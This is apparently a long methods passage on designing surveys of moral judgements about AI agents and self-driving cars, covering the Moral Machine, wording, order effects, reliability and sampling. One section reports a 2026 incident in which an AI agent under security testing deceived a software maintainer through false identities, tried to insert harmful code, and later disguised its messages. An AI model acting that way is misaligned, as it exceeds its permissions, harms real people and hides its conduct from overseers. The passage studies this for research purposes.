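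The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in a "Southern" cluster of Latin American countries and countries with French influence, where the preference for humans over pets was weaker than in the other clusters. The third cluster, "Western", covered North America and much of Europe. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made very little difference to the choices of the 492,921 people who gave personal details.

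These respondents volunteered after hearing about the site, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the US answers to match the population, every preference except the small one between pedestrians and passengers kept its direction and rank. This is reassuring, but weighting by sex, age, income and education can't correct for other differences between people who seek out a website about car crashes and people who don't. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

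Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reported that Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, objected that people "suggest some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". Criminals were not part of any of the nine factors. The researchers had added them, along with doctors and pregnant women, mostly to make the dilemmas less repetitive. Details added for variety can also produce findings, so they need as much care as the factors.

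### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine website who thought a car should ignore sex and age had no way to say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the lack of this option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each feature. About half had to choose which group to save, and the rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

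When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when it was an option. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other feature except the number of lives, where most people still wanted to save more.

In a reply published alongside the critique, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7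 percent), but 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording clearly matters, but it does not fully explain the preference for equality.

In a third study, 89.9 percent of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal features. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the second car considered age, sex and status together. Someone who wanted a car to spare children but ignore status could not express that preference.

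The reply also argued that visitors to the Moral Machine could have expressed equality by ignoring a feature and choosing on other grounds. In Bigman and Gray's first study, roughly 80 percent of participants chose equal treatment of children and elderly people. If the same share of Moral Machine visitors had ignored age, the gap between young and old could not have exceeded 0.20, even if everyone else had always spared the young. The actual gap was 0.49, so either far fewer visitors wanted age ignored, or many who did still used age when they had to choose.

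Awad and colleagues also let visitors who had made their 13 decisions set a slider for each factor, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 people, the most common setting was equality for sex, fitness and social status, but people still favoured the young and those who crossed legally. The sliders often started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. Even so, the two groups of researchers agree more than their exchange suggests, because both sets of data indicate that most people want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. The main remaining disagreement is about age.

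The location study could also leave out the option respondents prefer. If the assistant only ever shares with everyone, friends, the companion or no one, respondents may rate the companion-only policy highest even though nearly all of them would rather it asked first. Ajmeri and colleagues did not offer sharing with one specific person in their survey, although their own worked example needed that option. In the example, a student has promised to tell his mother where he is and meets an uncle who wants privacy. Under their method, the student's assistant should share his location only with his mother.

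A small pilot can reveal missing answer options. The researcher shows people the scenarios, asks them to write what the assistant should have done, and adds any answer that comes up often. The researcher should describe the new option's drawbacks as plainly as those of the other options. For example, "ask first" sounds better than "interrupt her dinner to ask", though both describe the same action. If people might pick the new option to avoid a hard choice, the researcher can offer it to a random half of the respondents and compare the halves.

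### Text, pictures and other media

Respondents can read about the dinner, watch it or take part in it. Each medium gives them different information, some of which the researcher does not control.

| Medium | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One word can change while everything else stays the same | Readers imagine the missing details differently |
| Picture | People take it in quickly, in any language | They may misread who is in it, or react to a face |
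| Video | It shows timing and tone of voice | An actor may play the two versions differently |
| Virtual reality | The respondent is inside the scene | The equipment limits numbers, and its novelty may affect answers |
| Action log | It shows what the agent did, in order | Readers may miss the line that matters |
| Live interaction | The agent's conduct affects the respondent directly | The agent may behave differently with each person |

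The layout of a written scenario probably matters little. In *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020) randomly assigned 408 university students to read scenarios as either running text or a table, and found no difference between the formats across 7,895 ratings.

The change from pictures to words may matter more. Visitors to the Moral Machine saw drawings by default and could click to read a description. Those who read it showed stronger preferences, in the same directions and almost the same order. This suggests that some people who relied on the drawings had not noticed, for instance, that a character was a doctor. But visitors chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The three clusters of countries also appeared among those who used only the pictures.

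Live interaction also turns the respondent from an observer into a participant, which may itself affect how responsible the agent seems. A researcher who wants to isolate the medium's effect should keep the events the same and randomly assign people to, say, a text or a video of them. Treischl and Wolbring list the realism and complexity of scenarios among the questions researchers have yet to settle, so it would be unwise to assume that a more lifelike medium gives better answers.

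For agents that use tools, an action log may be necessary, because the final message alone gives little idea of what the agent left out. But a full log can run to hundreds of steps, and most of the public can't read computer commands. A workable compromise is a plain-language summary that a second person checks against the log, with the full log available on request.

### Scenarios from documented incidents

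Scenarios about software agents are harder to invent than scenarios about familiar events such as dinners, because few people know what a language model with internet access might do. It therefore helps to start from something an agent did. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one such case from July 2026, when the institute was testing how well AI agents solve cybersecurity challenges. One agent tried to get a harmful change into a real, publicly available piece of software, and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. A human reviewer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

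The writer first has to decide which act respondents will judge. This agent deceived someone, tried to introduce harmful code and later altered its earlier messages to look harmless. A single rating of the whole episode would not show which of these people objected to. The writer also leaves out the names of the model, the company and the institute, because respondents may already have opinions about them, and describes the act in general terms so that the text can't serve as instructions. A scenario about the deception might read:

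"An institute is testing how well a software agent solves security puzzles. The agent may use the internet to download tools. Its instructions don't cover contacting people. To solve the puzzle, the agent tries to get a harmful change into a free program. It writes under invented names to the volunteer who maintains the program and urges him to accept the change, but he refuses."

The researcher can then take three factors from the report. The instructions could forbid contacting people or not mention it. The volunteer could accept or refuse, since people may judge a failed attempt more leniently. The puzzle could be solvable or not. In some of the institute's runs, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not succeed within the intended limits, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. With two levels each, the factors make eight scenarios. A control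 group would read a version about a human security tester. Only one of the eight scenarios can closely match the real event, so the researcher should tell respondents that the scenarios are adapted from an incident, not that they happened.

Incidents attract attention because they are unusual. AISI, for example, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model. Ratings of scenarios based on these incidents show how people judge that kind of conduct, but not how acceptable they find agents' behaviour overall. A study of overall acceptability would also need scenarios based on the uneventful runs.

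### What respondents need to know about the agent

People judge an agent partly by what it was told to do, what it knew and what it was allowed to do. If the scenario leaves out these details, respondents guess. The bank-hacking experiment showed how much blame can depend on who chose the method, so scenarios should include that information.

The scenario should state the agent's instructions, including both the task and any limits. In the AISI tests, nobody told the agent either to deceive people or not to. Respondents who read only that nobody told it to deceive people will probably blame it more than those who also read that nobody told it not to.

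A scenario should say what an agent's access was for, because access is easy to confuse with permission. AISI gave its agents an open internet connection so that they could download tools, and had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agent could contact strangers, but that doesn't mean the institute approved of it. The access may also shift attention to the people who granted it. Willison (2026), a software developer who commented on the report, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters. A study of this incident should therefore ask about the institute as well as the agent. In the location study, the equivalent question is whether the student turned on automatic sharing or the company turned it on by default.

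The agent's knowledge is the hardest of the three to describe. In the Moral Machine, the car identified every character correctly and predicted every death with certainty, which no real car could do. In the AISI case, by contrast, the technical report that Willison quotes leaves it unclear how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people, and the agent seems, according to the report, to have picked its target by mistake. A scenario with the line "the agent knew he was a real person" would present as fact something the investigators could not establish.

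A better approach is to make the unsettled fact another factor. In one version, the agent writes in its working notes that the volunteer is a real person, and in another it writes that he is part of the test. The survey can't establish what happened in July 2026, but it can show how much the answer would matter to people. Describing the notes also avoids loaded words such as "knew" and "believed". Similarly, the dinner scenario can place the co-worker's request either in a message the assistant had processed or in a conversation it could not hear.

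Other details can stay vague. Rader's scenarios averaged 62 words and described the main character only as "somebody like you", so that respondents could imagine whatever made the person similar to them. She also accepted that respondents might understand the technology in slightly different ways, because she was studying social influence. A study of blame needs to describe the technology more precisely, since two people who imagine different instructions are judging different acts.

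Extra information can also steer people. Ajmeri and colleagues asked their 58 respondents to choose sharing policies twice. The first time, respondents learned only the place and the companion. The second time, they also read which values (pleasure, privacy, recognition or security) sharing would promote or harm. The first round was meant to help them imagine the situations and the second to help them make informed decisions. But everyone did the rounds in the same order, so a more private choice in the second round could be due to the information, the appearance of the word "privacy" on the page, or the extra time to think. Giving the information to a random half of the respondents in the first round would separate the effect of the text from the effect of answering twice.

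## Wording questions and choosing answer formats

The same opinion can look like approval or disapproval depending on how the researcher asks about it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla read about the dinner where a co-worker objected and the student's assistant still shared her location with all her friends. They answer in three formats (the answers are invented).

| | Was it acceptable? | How acceptable was it, from 1 to 7? | Which is better, sharing with friends or with everyone? |
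|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | 3 | Friends |
| Ben | Yes | 5 | Friends |
| Carla | No | 1 | Friends |

Ana thinks the assistant was wrong to share, but not badly wrong. A yes-or-no survey counts her as an opponent, just like Carla, who objects far more strongly. In the forced choice, Ana picks sharing with friends only because sharing with everyone would be worse, and a careless reader of the results would think she supports it.

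### What each format can show

| Format | What it yields | What it can't show | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The share of people who accept an act | How strongly they feel | Opinion reports |
| Rating scale | The strength of each judgement | Whether two people mean the same by a 5 | Experiments that compare versions of a scenario |
| Forced choice between two acts | Which act a person prefers | Indifference, or rejection of both | Comparing agents' outputs |
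| Ranking | The order of all the options | The distance between neighbours | Simulated agents that take the best option available |
| Best-worst choice | The top and bottom of a short list | The order in the middle | Long lists of values, shown a few at a time |
| Dividing points | The relative weight of each option | How much the person cares about the whole list | Weights in a utility |
| Free text | Reasons and options the researcher had not thought of | How common a view is, since people leave things out | Pilots, and explaining other answers |

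Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), which covers 100 uses of AI, asked people yes-or-no questions about the moral qualities of 12 applications, because this format had worked in a pilot and tired people less. The researchers still used a 7-point scale for acceptability, the judgement they were trying to explain.

Ratings carry more information, but people use scales differently. One respondent may give a 5 to anything they have no complaint about, while another reserves a 5 for conduct they admire. A within-subject design avoids most of this problem.

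Rankings and best-worst choices avoid it too, since they record only order. With four sharing policies, there are six pairs to compare. A full ranking shows which policy the person thinks is better in every pair, while picking the best and the worst shows this for every pair except the two middle policies. Neither format shows whether the person finds their favourite acceptable. Dividing 100 points among privacy, safety and pleasure shows how much more one value matters than another, but someone who cares deeply about all three can give the same answer as someone who hardly cares about any.

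The same people can give different answers in different formats. Moral Machine visitors, for example, favoured high-status characters in their choices but most often set the status slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suspect an implicit bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on. The labelled slider may also have made the topic obvious, leading people to give the respectable answer. I would use the choices to predict what people do under pressure and the sliders to advise a policymaker. Forced choice is also not a neutral standard for checking ratings. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

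### Midpoints and "it depends"

A 4 on a 7-point scale can mean that the respondent thought the assistant's conduct was neither good nor bad, didn't know, or didn't want to think about it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) used a four-point scale with no neutral answer to prevent the third kind of response, citing research on people who pick the middle to save effort. Forcing participants to lean one way was useful in that study because it had to sort them into supporters and opponents of remote work. In an opinion survey, a scale like this would make people without a view on location sharing invent one.

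Surveys usually work better when they keep the midpoint for real neutrality and offer "don't know" and "it depends" as separate options. Respondents who pick "it depends" then write what it depends on. If many of them write, for example, "whether her friends already knew where she was", the scenario lacks a fact that respondents need.

People often choose extra options when a survey offers them. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, about half of which concern decisions by AI agents. One was a compromise that kept a central aim of each original act. The other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the dilemma had left out. Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose one of the added options about 60 percent of the time. The compromises were likely to be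 popular because they kept something from both sides, but a survey with only the original two acts would have missed what most of these people wanted.

Language models can help draft such options. In a study by Choi and colleagues, people chose GPT-5's options, which the researchers had filtered, about as often as human-written ones (62.2 versus 60.4 percent), though the two sets belonged to different dilemmas. The 15 models tested chose GPT-5's options 82 percent of the time and the human-written ones only 41 percent, so I would not let a model select the final options.

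An added option also has to specify what the agent would do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out that Bigman and Gray's option "treat people equally" rules out considering sex or age but leaves open whether the car should swerve. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with three specific rules: choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or do nothing. Participants found doing nothing the most attractive. In the location study, "respect everyone's wishes" would be just as vague, because the student and her co-worker may want different things.

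### Paying people to match the commonest answer

Researchers sometimes need to know what a group considers appropriate, regardless of what its members privately think. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, devised a game to measure this. They had 199 people read about someone dividing money with a stranger and rate every possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the researchers drew one situation and one division at random. Anyone whose rating of that division matched the most common rating in the session earned an extra $5 or $10.

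The payment favours no particular answer, because people earn the bonus for any rating that most others also give. But they can't talk to each other, so they need an obvious answer to choose, and a shared norm provides one. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral category because it would have been another obvious choice.

They scored the four answers −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averaged them to get N(a), the appropriateness of an act a. In one version of the story, the person started with $10 and could give some away. In the other, both people started with $5, and one of them could give or take. Ending up with $8 against the stranger's $2 scored −0.44 when it meant giving $2 but −0.67 when it meant taking $3. The money was the same, so the norm applies to the act and not just to the outcome. The researchers then modelled what a separate group did with real money by giving each act the utility

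u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money the person ends up with, V its value to that person, and γ how much the person cares about doing what others find appropriate.

Respondents in the location study could play the same game by rating how socially appropriate each sharing policy is. Suppose 70 percent privately see nothing wrong with sharing with friends, but nearly everyone expects others to disapprove. The most common answer in the game would be "inappropriate", so the game measures the perceived norm rather than people's own views. The game pays respondents, which gives them a reason to guess carefully that was missing from Rader's unpaid estimates of neighbours' opinions. But players are predicting other players' predictions, so they can earn money from a mistaken belief about what others think if enough of them share it.

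The researcher also has to say whose answers to match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked about tipping and punctuality, and had people match either someone from their own university or someone defined by place of birth. Students in the location study could similarly be asked to match other students or people their parents' age. The role players imagine themselves in may matter less. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found much the same norms among people in the role of giver, receiver and uninvolved third party. If that holds beyond dividing money, researchers could learn the norm without recruiting people whose companions have exposed them.

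### How order changes answers

Judgements of one scenario depend on which scenarios came before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers, other academics and non-academics. One pair of trolley-problem scenarios involved saving five people by pushing a man in front of the runaway vehicle ("Push") or by diverting the vehicle so that it kills one person instead ("Switch"). According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *instability of philosophers judgments* (2011), 73 percent of philosophers judged the two acts equally good or bad when they read Push first, but only 54 percent when they read Switch first. The figures were 71 and 55 percent for other academics, and 68 and 53 percent for non-academics.

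Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tested whether expertise or reflection would reduce the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the Switch version of the trolley problem averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Half the participants read instructions to consider other versions of the case and had to wait 15 seconds before each answer. They took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. Order also affected philosophers, including those who specialised in ethics, as much as it affected the other participants. Recruiting experts or telling people to think harder is therefore unlikely to remove the order effect.

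The full-point order effect may not carry over to judgements of location sharing. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* names two leading explanations for order effects in these dilemmas: the emotions that a case arouses and the causal structure of the act. If emotion is responsible, order should matter less in a case about a dinner than in one about a railway track, but if causal structure is responsible, the lower stakes may make no difference.

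The effects were smaller in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked people about rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, with the topics in random order. Proposing government regulation changed answers by about 4 points more when a topic came second than when it came first, and by about 3 points more when it came third. The effect of proposing international regulation was also about 3 points larger when a topic came third, while the effect of prioritizing safety hardly changed.

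The researchers could detect these shifts only because they had randomised the order. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, everyone judged the moral qualities of each application before rating how acceptable it was. Someone who has just ticked "risky" and "dishonest" may feel bound to give a low rating, so the order may have strengthened the reported link between those qualities and acceptability. Vythilingam also gave everyone the questions in the same order, asking each one about society in general and about someone close to them. That order could partly explain why acceptance was higher when the question was about society.

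If half the respondents read the clinic scenario first and half read the restaurant scenario first, in random order, order effects average out across the group but remain in each person's ratings. This matters when a simulation copies individual respondents. Researchers can give everyone the same two or three practice scenarios, so that people start from the same comparison. They can also analyse everyone's first scenario separately, since nothing came before it.

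### How wording changes answers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested a change of words that left the facts alone. In one of their scenarios, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. When the programmes were described by how many people would be saved, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble, but 79 percent did when the description counted deaths. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent. (All four include answers to a similar scenario about a nuclear accident.)

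The word used for the judgement also matters. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) tested with 660 people whether terms such as "blame", "wrongness" and "permissibility" are interchangeable. They found that changing whether the act was legal affected judgements under every term, but had a larger effect on judgements of impermissibility. Asking whether the assistant's sharing was "permissible" may therefore lead people to think of privacy law or the app's terms of use, so "morally acceptable" is probably safer.

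The verb used to describe an act can influence how people judge it. In *The power of moral words* (2019), people chose how to divide money when the available acts had labels ranging from "stealing" to "donating", and the labels changed how generously they behaved. A second group of 221 people rated the words themselves from extremely wrong to extremely right, and those ratings accounted for the effect. Before writing the scenarios for the location study, the researcher could likewise ask a few dozen people to rate "shared", "sent", "disclosed", "revealed" and "leaked" without context, then use the verb rated nearest the middle.

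Balanced answer options don't make up for a loaded verb in the question. Vythilingam ended many questions with "something you agree or disagree with?", which gives both sides equal weight. But one question asked about a software guide "pretending to have memories", and few people approve of pretending. Another described a doll that discourages a girl from becoming a programmer, but then asked about using data to determine suitable careers for her. A respondent could object to the doll discouraging her but accept that use of data.

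Labels for the people and agents can mislead too. In the early experiments of *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, the AI had a name and the human was just "the executive". For the fifth, the researchers called the human Everett and presented the dilemma as the company's. They also shortened the introduction and explained the two roles in more detail, so the experiment can't show how much the old labels mattered. Changing only the label would isolate its effect. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) provides a model. Participants read the same 15 stories, and each person judged them with one of four words ("wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy").

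### Several questions for one construct

A single question can fail because of one odd word, so researchers often ask several questions about the same construct and add up the answers. In the values questionnaire that Vythilingam used, respondents read descriptions of 57 people, three for each of Schwartz's 19 values, and answer "How much like you is this person?" Four of the six possible answers express degrees of similarity and two express dissimilarity. Most people consider most values desirable, so finer distinctions are needed among the similarity answers.

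Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently such questions vary together. For k questions,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score).

In this invented example, five people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that sharing was acceptable (A), that the assistant did the right thing (B), and that it should have kept the location private (C). Agreement with C expresses disapproval, so the researcher reverses each answer to C by subtracting it from 8. The table shows the reversed values.

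| Respondent | A | B | C, reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Variance | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 31 |

Alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 11.5/31), or 0.94. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as the minimum. If the researcher forgets to reverse C, the variance of the totals drops to 8 and alpha becomes −0.66. A negative alpha nearly always means somebody scored a question backwards.

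A high Cronbach's alpha doesn't by itself show that a set of questions is a good measure. Alpha rises with the number of questions, so twenty questions with an average correlation of only 0.2 still reach 0.83. Three near-copies of one question will also produce a high alpha, even though they cover very little of the construct. Nor can alpha show that the questions measure permissibility, since answers to three questions about liking the assistant would also correlate. Checking whether people give the same answers on a later day requires a separate test.

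### Testing before launch

Think-aloud interviews reveal problems that don't show up in response statistics. The researcher asks perhaps eight people, one at a time, to read the scenarios and say what they are thinking as they choose an answer. One may take "friends" to mean her 600 contacts on a social network, and another may wonder whether the co-worker in a scenario is married to someone else. The researcher rewrites the text and interviews a few more people until the misunderstandings stop.

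Researchers can then use a larger pilot to shorten the questionnaire. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* began with 12 moral considerations and kept the five that best predicted acceptability among 120 people. Researchers should also decide during the pilot whether to ask for reasons before or after the ratings. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites evidence that rating scales can influence the open answers that follow them, which is a reason to put the free-text question first. But people who have just written out their reasons may rate differently, so a study of quick reactions should ask for the rating first.

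Comprehension questions test whether respondents understood the facts they need to make a judgement. Before asking for the judgement, the survey might include the question, "Did the co-worker want people to know where he was?" Anyone who gets it wrong reads the scenario again. If many people in the pilot sample get it wrong (say, a fifth), the problem is the scenario's wording.

Manipulation checks test whether respondents noticed the factor that the researcher varied. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, which came from either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". Afterwards they had to identify who had advised them and what the advice was. Such questions belong after the judgement, because asking people beforehand who gave the advice would reveal that the source matters.

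These checks differ from attention checks, which test whether someone is reading at all. Excluding people who fail these checks can bias comparisons between groups. Bigman and Gray asked participants, among other things, whether they had been able to choose equal treatment, and excluded 647 people who failed at least one of three checks. That left 1,129 people in the group without the option and 1,223 in the group with it. The difference in group size could be chance, but if one version is easier to remember, the exclusions leave different kinds of people in the two groups. Reporting the results with and without the exclusions shows whether they affect the findings.

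### Studies in several languages

Translation can change what a question measures. In back-translation, one translator puts the questionnaire into the new language, and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back. The researcher compares the result with the original and discusses the differences with both translators. This catches plain mistakes but can miss shifts in meaning. For example, the Spanish *culpa* can mean blame, fault or guilt. If the first translator uses it for "blame", the second may well turn it back into "blame", even if Spanish respondents take it to mean guilt. Think-aloud interviews in each language are a better way to detect such shifts.

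Measurement invariance means that the questions relate to the construct in the same way in every group. Researchers with several questions per construct usually test it in three steps:

- Configural invariance: the same questions belong together in each language.
- Metric invariance: a given difference in the construct changes the answers by the same amount, which researchers need before they compare the strength of relationships between countries.
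- Scalar invariance: people with the same view give the same answers on average, which researchers need before they compare countries' averages.

Suppose a translator renders "acceptable" with a word closer to "tolerable", and everyone's rating on that question rises by one point. The translated question fails the test for scalar invariance. A claim that people in that country are more relaxed about location sharing would be wrong, but the measured effect of a companion's objection within the country would not change.

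Vythilingam cites a study of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups that supports using Schwartz's values questionnaire across cultures. Many studies of artificial agents can't test whether their measures work the same way in different cultures. Komatsu and colleagues, for instance, measured blame in Japan and the United States with a single slider. With only one question, researchers can't tell a difference in blame from a difference in how people use the slider.

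## Choosing whom to ask and how many

A statement such as "most people accept what the assistant did" is about a particular group, which survey researchers call the target population. For the location study, this could be all adults in a country, people who use location-sharing apps, or people whose companions use them. These groups may disagree, and analysis can't recover the views of people who weren't surveyed, so the researcher has to choose the target population before recruiting anyone.

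### Whose judgement counts

The general public is the natural target for a study meant to inform laws or public rules, since those apply to everyone. Developers may also misjudge what the public wants. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked three groups of Americans to pick the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. In a sample matched to the census, 76 percent picked safety, and over 60 percent picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdsourcing workers mostly agreed with this sample. People who work on AI picked fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often, and rated most values less important in specific settings. For privacy, this gap in ratings was about as large as the drop when the scenario changed from a bank to a film-streaming service.

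The AI workers may not be typical of their profession, because 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter. They were also more liberal than the other respondents, and liberals tended to put fairness above performance. The AI workers did not differ reliably from the public on that trade-off when politics and other background factors were held constant.

Users are worth surveying because they know how an agent usually behaves and decide whether to keep it. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* that companies are more likely to act on ethical principles if customers want them to. Their choice experiment, with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, covered medical, financial and educational AI. On average, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. But 47 percent belonged to a group with no clear preference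 for any principle except responsibility, so the average describes many users badly. The applications were only just emerging, so the respondents were more potential customers than experienced users.

The people an agent affects have a different claim to be asked. The co-worker at the dinner didn't choose the assistant and can't switch it off, but he is the one harmed if it reveals where he is. Guessing such people's views from their experiences is risky. Jakesch and colleagues found that respondents who reported discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance. Most people are sometimes the user and sometimes the user's companion, so the location study could ask a random half of respondents to imagine being the student and the other half to imagine being the co-worker. But if revealing a location could put someone in danger, the study should also recruit people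 who have faced that danger.

Experts can say whether the assistant could have read the co-worker's message, or how hard it would be to make the assistant ask first, so there is good reason to consult them about the facts in a scenario. This doesn't show that their moral judgements are better, and the order of scenarios swayed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers as much as everyone else. Interviews may be more useful than ratings for learning how experts think. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a qualitative study of people who build AI agents, criticises the survey by Jakesch and colleagues for recording which values people chose but not how they reasoned.

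### Four kinds of sample

In a probability sample, the researcher draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. A panel company might draw home addresses from postal records, invite the residents by letter, and survey those who join online. In a quota sample, the company accepts willing people but controls the mix, for example by closing the survey to women once they fill half the places. A volunteer sample includes anyone who chooses to take part, as the Moral Machine did. Researchers can also recruit students who are easy to reach at a university, such as the 58 surveyed for *Elessar*; this is called a student sample.

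Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the first two kinds. In 2021, the centre put the same questions to 29,937 US adults in six samples. Three samples came from probability panels, and three from people who had signed up online, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education. The centre weighted all six identically and compared the answers with official figures on 28 measures, such as voting, health and work. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the quota samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the probability panels were off by 3.6 points and the quota samples by 11.2. Filling a quota for young people evidently doesn't ensure that the respondents are typical of their age group, though part of the error came from respondents who answered "yes" to almost everything.

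In a methods section, "representative" often means only that a company matched the sample to the population on a handful of characteristics. For Jakesch and colleagues, these were gender, age, race, region and household income. Bigman and Gray more cautiously describe their American and British samples in *Life and death decisions* as "quasi-representative". Exclusions can undo the matching. Jakesch and colleagues began with 743 people in their census-matched sample and kept 516 after attention checks, and those who failed may have differed from those who passed.

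Probability samples can still be biased, because researchers choose at random whom to invite, but the people invited decide whether to take part. All three of Pew's probability panels overestimated turnout at the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because civically active people are more willing to join. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, conclude in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that probability sampling is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. Pew's results don't support a conclusion that strong, since turnout was the only benchmark on which all three panels did consistently badly, but those results are now five years old.

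No official figure exists for how many people accept location sharing, so researchers can't directly measure the error in a survey's estimate. They can add a few questions for which reliable population figures do exist, such as whether the respondent smokes. If the sample differs greatly from those figures, its moral judgements may be unrepresentative too, though a close match wouldn't prove that they are typical.

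### When a convenience sample is good enough

A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to recruit, such as students or platform workers. It may give an accurate estimate of how much one factor changes people's judgement of an act, even if its estimate of how many people accept the act is wrong.

Random assignment makes the groups within an experiment comparable, but the participants may still differ from the wider population. List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, argues that letting people decide whether to enter an experiment creates the same kind of bias as letting them choose their own treatment. In a hypothetical case, 5 percent of the population would volunteer for the location study, and the companion's objection lowers acceptance by 20 points among them and by 10 points among everyone else. Researchers would measure a 20-point drop, while the drop across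 the whole population would be 10.5 points. If the objection had the same effect on both groups, there would be no bias, even if the volunteers were unusual in other ways.

The main question is therefore how much effects differ between people, and the evidence is mixed. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 experiments on nationally representative American samples with repetitions on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. They estimated effects separately for 16 kinds of people, such as women, conservatives and people over 60. Estimates from the two kinds of sample differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, but were never significant in opposite directions. They conclude that the samples agreed mainly because most effects were about the same for everyone. But these were online experiments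 with Americans, mostly on social and political attitudes, and none was a conjoint experiment.

Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023), in *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, found much larger differences. They ran identical experiments on ten online panels and a student laboratory sample, with over 11,000 people in all. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when a text counts deaths instead of lives saved, had a size of 0.96 on the platform Prolific and 0.31 on Mechanical Turk. The default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, was smaller on Prolific (0.29) than on Mechanical Turk (0.76). The two platforms also gave different results for the trolley problem. Attentive respondents showed larger framing effects, and people who had seen the experiment before showed smaller ones. Attention, experience and measures of intelligence explained the differences between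 panels better than age, gender and education did.

*Exposing Omitted Moderators* deliberately used panels that differed, while Coppock and colleagues compared two groups of Americans answering online. This difference in sampling may explain much of the disagreement. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) reports that results varied less between populations than between study designs or methods of analysis, but cautions that the number of studies was small. In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson reply that any such finding depends on which populations the researchers sampled.

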